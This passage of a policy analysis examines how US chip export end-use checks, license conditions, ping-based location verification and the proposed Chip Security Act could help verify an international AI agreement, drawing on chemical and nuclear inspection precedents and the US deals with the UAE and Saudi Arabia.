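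Syria's old declaration left out a lot. It listed 26 sites, but information given to the OPCW suggests that more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 inspectors discovered dozens of undeclared munitions, Guldogan (2026) reported in *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy*. By August inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* counts 19 of the 26 problems as still open.

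Earlier inspections in Iran left a baseline. The IAEA estimated that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which is close to the level needed for a bomb. The agency can't say where that uranium is now, but Iran will have to account for that amount if inspectors return. In September 2026, the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The referral came 15 months after the first attacks, which would be far too slow for an AI agreement that had to stop a three-month training run.

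The North Korean case moved faster. The Board declared a breach within two months of asking for the special inspection, more than 13 years before the country's first nuclear test. Other governments had a warning and a legal basis for acting on it.

During China's halt to the Bureau's end-use checks before October 2022, nobody could say how much had gone unchecked, because China had never declared all of its controlled American goods. The terms of the 2004 Understanding are classified, so other governments couldn't tell whether China had broken them, and no international body was responsible for finding out.

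## Could stronger checks serve an AI agreement?

The best argument for building on end-use checks is that they already exist. In fiscal year 2025, American officers completed checks in 73 countries, none of which had to ratify a treaty first. A new inspectorate can take years to set up. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, but its inspectors could not begin inspections until it took effect in April 1997.

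The checks also come with goods that buyers and their governments want. The Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report describes recent trade agreements that require several countries to align with US export controls and coordinate on enforcing them. The United States could ask for visits in similar deals, without negotiating a separate AI treaty with each country.

This argument is strongest for countries that buy American chips, don't make their own and have good relations with the United States. Reforms could make the checks more useful in those countries, but most would improve only one or two of access, recognition and coverage.

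### More officers and automated targeting

The Bureau may soon be able to afford many more visits. Its fiscal year 2026 budget was set to include at least $10 million for enforcing limits on who uses advanced chips and how, according to Mondaq (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) assumes that a new Bureau employee costs about $240,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for about 41 employees for a year.

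Officers abroad cost more than that, and some of the money will go to agents and analysts at home. But if the Bureau added only 15 officers, and each made 147 checks a year (roughly the recent average), they would add about 2,200 checks a year, more than doubling the current total.

More visits would improve coverage but not access, because host governments could still delay them. Inspectors would get better at recognizing what they see only if the Bureau hired people who understand data centers and gave them enough time. Two engineers who spend a week at one large site might learn more than ten officers on short visits.

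Automated targeting would also improve coverage by sending officers where diversion looks more likely. A program could score every export record for warning signs, such as a newly registered buyer or a freight company from an earlier diversion case. It could also compare each order with the electricity supply at the buyer's building. A server with eight H100 chips uses up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 such servers need up to about 10 megawatts. A company that orders 1,000 servers for a building with a 2-megawatt connection probably plans to send most of them somewhere else.

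But the program can score only declared exports, and it would learn from smugglers who got caught, so the Bureau would still need some random checks.

### What could a chip license require?

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful AI chips to China, replacing a presumption of denial. Its new rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), requires much more information than an ordinary license does.

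Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips to confirm that they are no more powerful than the license allows. The laboratory chooses the sample and can't have a financial stake in the sale. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers. It must also list any remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or that have parent companies there.

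If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter has to verify that the buyer won't pass on model weights trained on those chips to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless the Bureau agrees. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The rule also caps the total performance of the chips that go to China at half the total for the same product shipped to American customers.

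These conditions mostly improve recognition. The laboratory test establishes what the chips are, and an officer can compare the list of remote users with the buyer's contracts. The test would be more useful if the laboratory also recorded a cryptographic identity built into each chip. An officer could later run a cryptographic check of that identity, which a fake server with a copied serial number would fail.

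The clause on model weights comes closest to what an AI agreement might need, because it restricts what happens to a model after training. It is also the hardest to check, because a company can send weights over a network in minutes or hours.

The Bureau of Industry and Security writes that it will "routinely confirm" parts of the exporter's certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate". Those methods could include end-use checks, but the rule does not require the buyer to admit American officers or auditors.

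The Bureau could write an access condition into each license. The buyer might have to admit officers within 72 hours, let them choose which servers to examine, and keep records of who used the chips. The buyer could also send a locked copy of those records to an outside auditor every day, so that it couldn't rewrite them before a visit. Outside China, these conditions would improve access and recognition, as long as the host government allowed the visits.

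A Chinese company can't agree to such a condition on its own. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) bars it from accepting, or even promising to accept, a foreign government's on-site inspection related to export controls without the Ministry of Commerce's consent. The fine can reach 3 million yuan, or about $440,000, and in the worst cases the ministry can suspend the company's operations.

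The Bureau could get around this by requiring the ministry's written consent with the license application, much as it already requires End-User Statements. The ministry would then have to decide while the Bureau could still withhold the chips. The ministry could change its mind after delivery, but it would be breaking a written promise about a particular data center.

All this depends on sales, because the Bureau can attach conditions to a license only if someone applies for one. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia told investors in November 2026 it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

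### Do the Gulf agreements allow US visits?

The American deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia could in principle settle the question of host-government consent, because the governments made commitments. The UAE deal reportedly allows the country to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*.

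A rule that took effect on July 10, 2026 lets approved buyers in the UAE receive advanced chips without a license. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes three groups of approved buyers: UAE government agencies, two UAE artificial intelligence companies, and local subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies. It mentions tougher requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, but no right for American officers to visit.

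Other public accounts don't mention a visit clause either. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the State Department promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" after a meeting in March 2026. That phrase doesn't specify who has to demonstrate compliance or how. There is even less detail on Saudi Arabia, where the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote only that both deals have "strong security conditions". The agreements or the companies' contracts could still contain a visit clause that these accounts leave out.

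The accounts do describe monitoring by the buyer. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has built a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment, which governs how it uses its American chips, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42*. In remarks on the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* page, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said G42 had voluntarily begun building a platform to track "every token on their cluster". A token is a small piece of the text that a model reads or writes.

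If the tracking works, it would help with recognition, where physical visits are weakest. But G42 has an interest in a clean record, so the parties to an AI agreement would want someone else to test the system, preferably by running undeclared work on the cluster to see whether the system detects it.

License-free access also removes the license conditions that could have required visits, although the Bureau can still drop a buyer from the approved list. The two UAE companies' approval ends automatically on April 6, 2027 unless they "become US companies", a phrase Morgan Lewis notes the rule doesn't define.

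If they did become American companies, the Bureau could demand records from them in the United States and punish them there if they refused. But its officers would still need the UAE's consent to walk through a data center in Abu Dhabi.

The approved list also includes the UAE's Ministry of Defense and armed forces. Approving an American ally's military may be sensible, but it would be awkward under an agreement that restricted military uses of AI.

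Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become a template for other partner countries. If so, later deals could include a fixed number of visits each year, a deadline for admitting officers, and permission to share the results with the other parties to an AI agreement. Governments would probably accept these terms more readily before receiving the chips than after.

### How can a chip report its location?

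Instead of sending an officer to a chip, the Bureau could have a computer contact it over the internet. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers from Singapore, so it isn't in China. If somebody moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

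The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, or another computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer in its place. A smuggler can slow a reply down but can't make it arrive faster than light would allow, so a fast, properly signed reply is good evidence of where the chip is. A slow reply could come from a smuggled chip or a bad connection, and a missing one could mean the chip is switched off, so someone may still have to visit.

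Checking chips remotely would greatly improve coverage, because one server can contact thousands of chips every day. It would also help somewhat with access. At Northgate, the invented data center company, the 12 servers in the locked cage could have responded without anyone finding the key. The non-working replicas that prosecutors describe in the Liaw case couldn't have responded. But a company can disconnect its chips, and a government can block the messages at the border.

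Stronger checks improve detection only of a chip's location, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would correctly report that it was in Malaysia.

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, software called Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The software monitored more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is a useful start, but the UAE alone can reportedly import five times as many in a year.

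The software runs on the customer's servers and sends data to a service Nvidia operates. According to TecnoAndroid, it works with three generations of chips but can cryptographically confirm that a chip is genuine only for the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to the oldest of the three, so a large stock of fairly powerful chips would have weaker protection against faked replies. Nvidia has not disclosed the penalty for noncompliance, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

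Nvidia will also continue its own visits to customers after delivery. The visits could add a lot of coverage, since a company that size can hire far more people than the Bureau. But Nvidia makes money from the customers it would inspect, and the exporter's own audit in the Liaw case allegedly counted fake servers.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make tracking compulsory. The first version of the House's *Chip Security Act*, from May 2025, would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law.

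A US House of Representatives draft from that July was more flexible. It let exporters choose among regular audits at the buyer's premises, certification by an American company that kept control of the chips, ping-based verification, and other methods that Commerce accepted. It also allowed Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every covered chip abroad.

That record could be the most valuable part for an AI agreement. It would come closer than anything so far to a national declaration of chips, since it would cover whole stocks rather than the single shipment covered by an end-use check. The parties could compare it with manufacturers' production figures and look for discrepancies. But it would leave out Chinese-made chips and every chip in the United States.

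Exporters or their contractors, rather than the Bureau's officers, would probably have to do most of the on-site audits. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to require only ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, and they would mostly write rules, process applications and prepare reports.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defense bill. The Trump administration had still not endorsed it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final defense package, Eastland reported. Both houses still had to pass the package, though Congress has passed a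 defense bill every year for decades.

One of manufacturers' two main objections is that tracking may not be feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, so this rests on Foster's word. However, Nvidia now requires some customers to accept tracking, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. A more serious doubt is whether it would work against a smuggler with good engineers.

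The other objection is about security. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies that the bill's text forbids reading it as requiring a kill switch.

This answers the objection to the bill as written, but foreign buyers may worry about later legislation. Foster told reporters that he planned a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced chips, with the license verified before the chips could connect. To a buyer, a chip that needs American permission to connect is not very different from one with a kill switch.

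China has raised similar concerns. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20 chip, and cited American proposals to add tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China's concerns may be partly tactical, since Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips. But few governments would want equipment in their sensitive data centers to report regularly to a company in a rival country.

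The parties to an AI agreement could reduce this problem by having a neutral body run the servers that contact the chips. Each government could inspect the software, and the neutral body could pass on only a yes or no for each chip. The United States would then have to give up exclusive control of the data, and American chips at home would presumably have to respond to the servers too.

### Could the United States and China exchange visits?

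China's export control system now resembles the American one in several ways. A State Council regulation, in force since December 2024, allows the Ministry of Commerce to verify foreign buyers of Chinese dual-use goods, including on site, and to list those it can't verify.

| | American Unverified List | Chinese watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Why a company goes on it | Officers could not complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control | The company did not cooperate or supply documents in time, so the ministry could not verify it |
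| What the company loses | Goods under license exceptions | Goods under general licenses or simple registration |
| Extra paperwork | A signed statement from the company for exports that need no license | A risk assessment from the exporter with each license application |
| How it gets off | Usually by passing a check | By cooperating and passing verification |
| Stricter list | Entity List | Control list |

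The regulation also provides for cooperation with other countries under treaties or on the basis of "equality and reciprocity". The ministry could therefore agree in advance to a set number of American visits, and the United States could accept the same number of visits by Chinese officers.

The obvious exchange, in which each country checks how its exports are used in the other, would be lopsided. American officers would visit Chinese data centers that contain American chips. Chinese officers would visit American companies that buy controlled Chinese goods, such as rare earth materials. Few of those companies train AI models, so even with an equal number of visits, China would learn less about American AI than the United States would learn about Chinese AI.

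China might try to stretch its rules to cover American data centers. The regulation lets the ministry apply its controls to some foreign-made products that contain Chinese items. If a server contained a controlled Chinese material, the ministry could perhaps claim an interest in where it went. But that would be a strange basis for letting Chinese officers count chips in American data centers, and the United States would probably reject it.

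A fair exchange would need a list of data centers in both countries, chosen by size rather than by where their equipment came from. The two governments would have to agree on deadlines, what officers could see and how to protect trade secrets. Such an agreement would amount to an inspection treaty, because officers would enter a data center on the basis that both governments had agreed to open it, whether or not it contained anything from the officers' own country.

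Calling the arrangement a memorandum might let the president avoid a Senate vote, but Congress would probably still have to pass a law to make an unwilling American company admit Chinese officers. American intelligence agencies would worry about what those officers learned, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about American officers.

Still, export visits could be a useful first step. The two sides might try them at five volunteer sites each, to find out whether officers can count chips without learning too much else. If even that failed, negotiators would know before they designed a larger system.

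### Sole verification, stopgap or supplement?

Strengthened checks could serve an AI agreement as its only form of verification, as a stopgap until treaty inspections began, or as a supplement to those inspections.

If stronger end-use checks were the only form of verification, the agreement would depend on American licensing policy, which changes often. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued worldwide chip controls in January 2025 and announced in May that it would replace them. In July 2026 it told Congress that it no longer planned to replace them, according to Morgan Lewis, and in November it imposed new license requirements on five countries. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, defended the H200 rule in a Bureau press release by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". That is reasonable for export controls, but an agreement needs its verification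 to stay in place for years.

Either tightening or loosening US export controls could make the checks useless. If the United States stops selling chips to a country, buyers there no longer lose anything by refusing a visit. If it lifts the license requirement, the access conditions attached to licenses disappear too. An American president could do either for reasons unrelated to AI safety, perhaps as part of a tariff deal.

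The other parties could ask the United States to promise to keep the checks running and the license conditions in place. But then they would be negotiating a treaty obligation about inspections, which relying on the checks was supposed to avoid.

The case for using US checks as a stopgap is better than the case for using them as a permanent substitute for treaty inspections. Suppose governments sign an agreement in 2028 and need three years to set up an inspectorate. Meanwhile, American officers could record the chips at large data centers in countries that allowed it, and location software could show whether the chips moved. The new inspectors would then have a baseline for those countries and wouldn't have to reconstruct three years of purchases.

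However, a stopgap can easily become permanent. The United States would learn about other countries' data centers without admitting anyone to its own, so it would have little reason to hurry toward treaty inspections. Other governments could cite the checks when asked why those inspections hadn't started. China would probably anticipate this and refuse to take part.

An expiry date on American access would help. The parties could agree that this access would end after three years unless inspectors could visit American sites too. This would put some pressure on Washington to allow those visits, but a delay in the negotiations could leave the agreement with no verification.

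If the checks supplemented treaty inspections, the inspectors would be responsible for verifying compliance. The Bureau would give them export records, serial numbers and leads from its investigations, which they would have trouble getting anywhere else. For example, if a state declared 40,000 American chips but the Bureau had records of 52,000 shipped there, the inspectors would know to ask about the other 12,000.

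Companies might stop trusting the inspectors. A data center manager who thinks an honest answer to a treaty inspector could put the company on the Entity List will say as little as possible. The host government might also suspect the inspectors of collecting evidence for American trade sanctions and restrict their access.

The parties could limit this by letting the Bureau send its records to the inspectors but barring the inspectors from sending their findings back for use in export cases. The United States might find that hard to accept if an inspector found a large number of smuggled chips.
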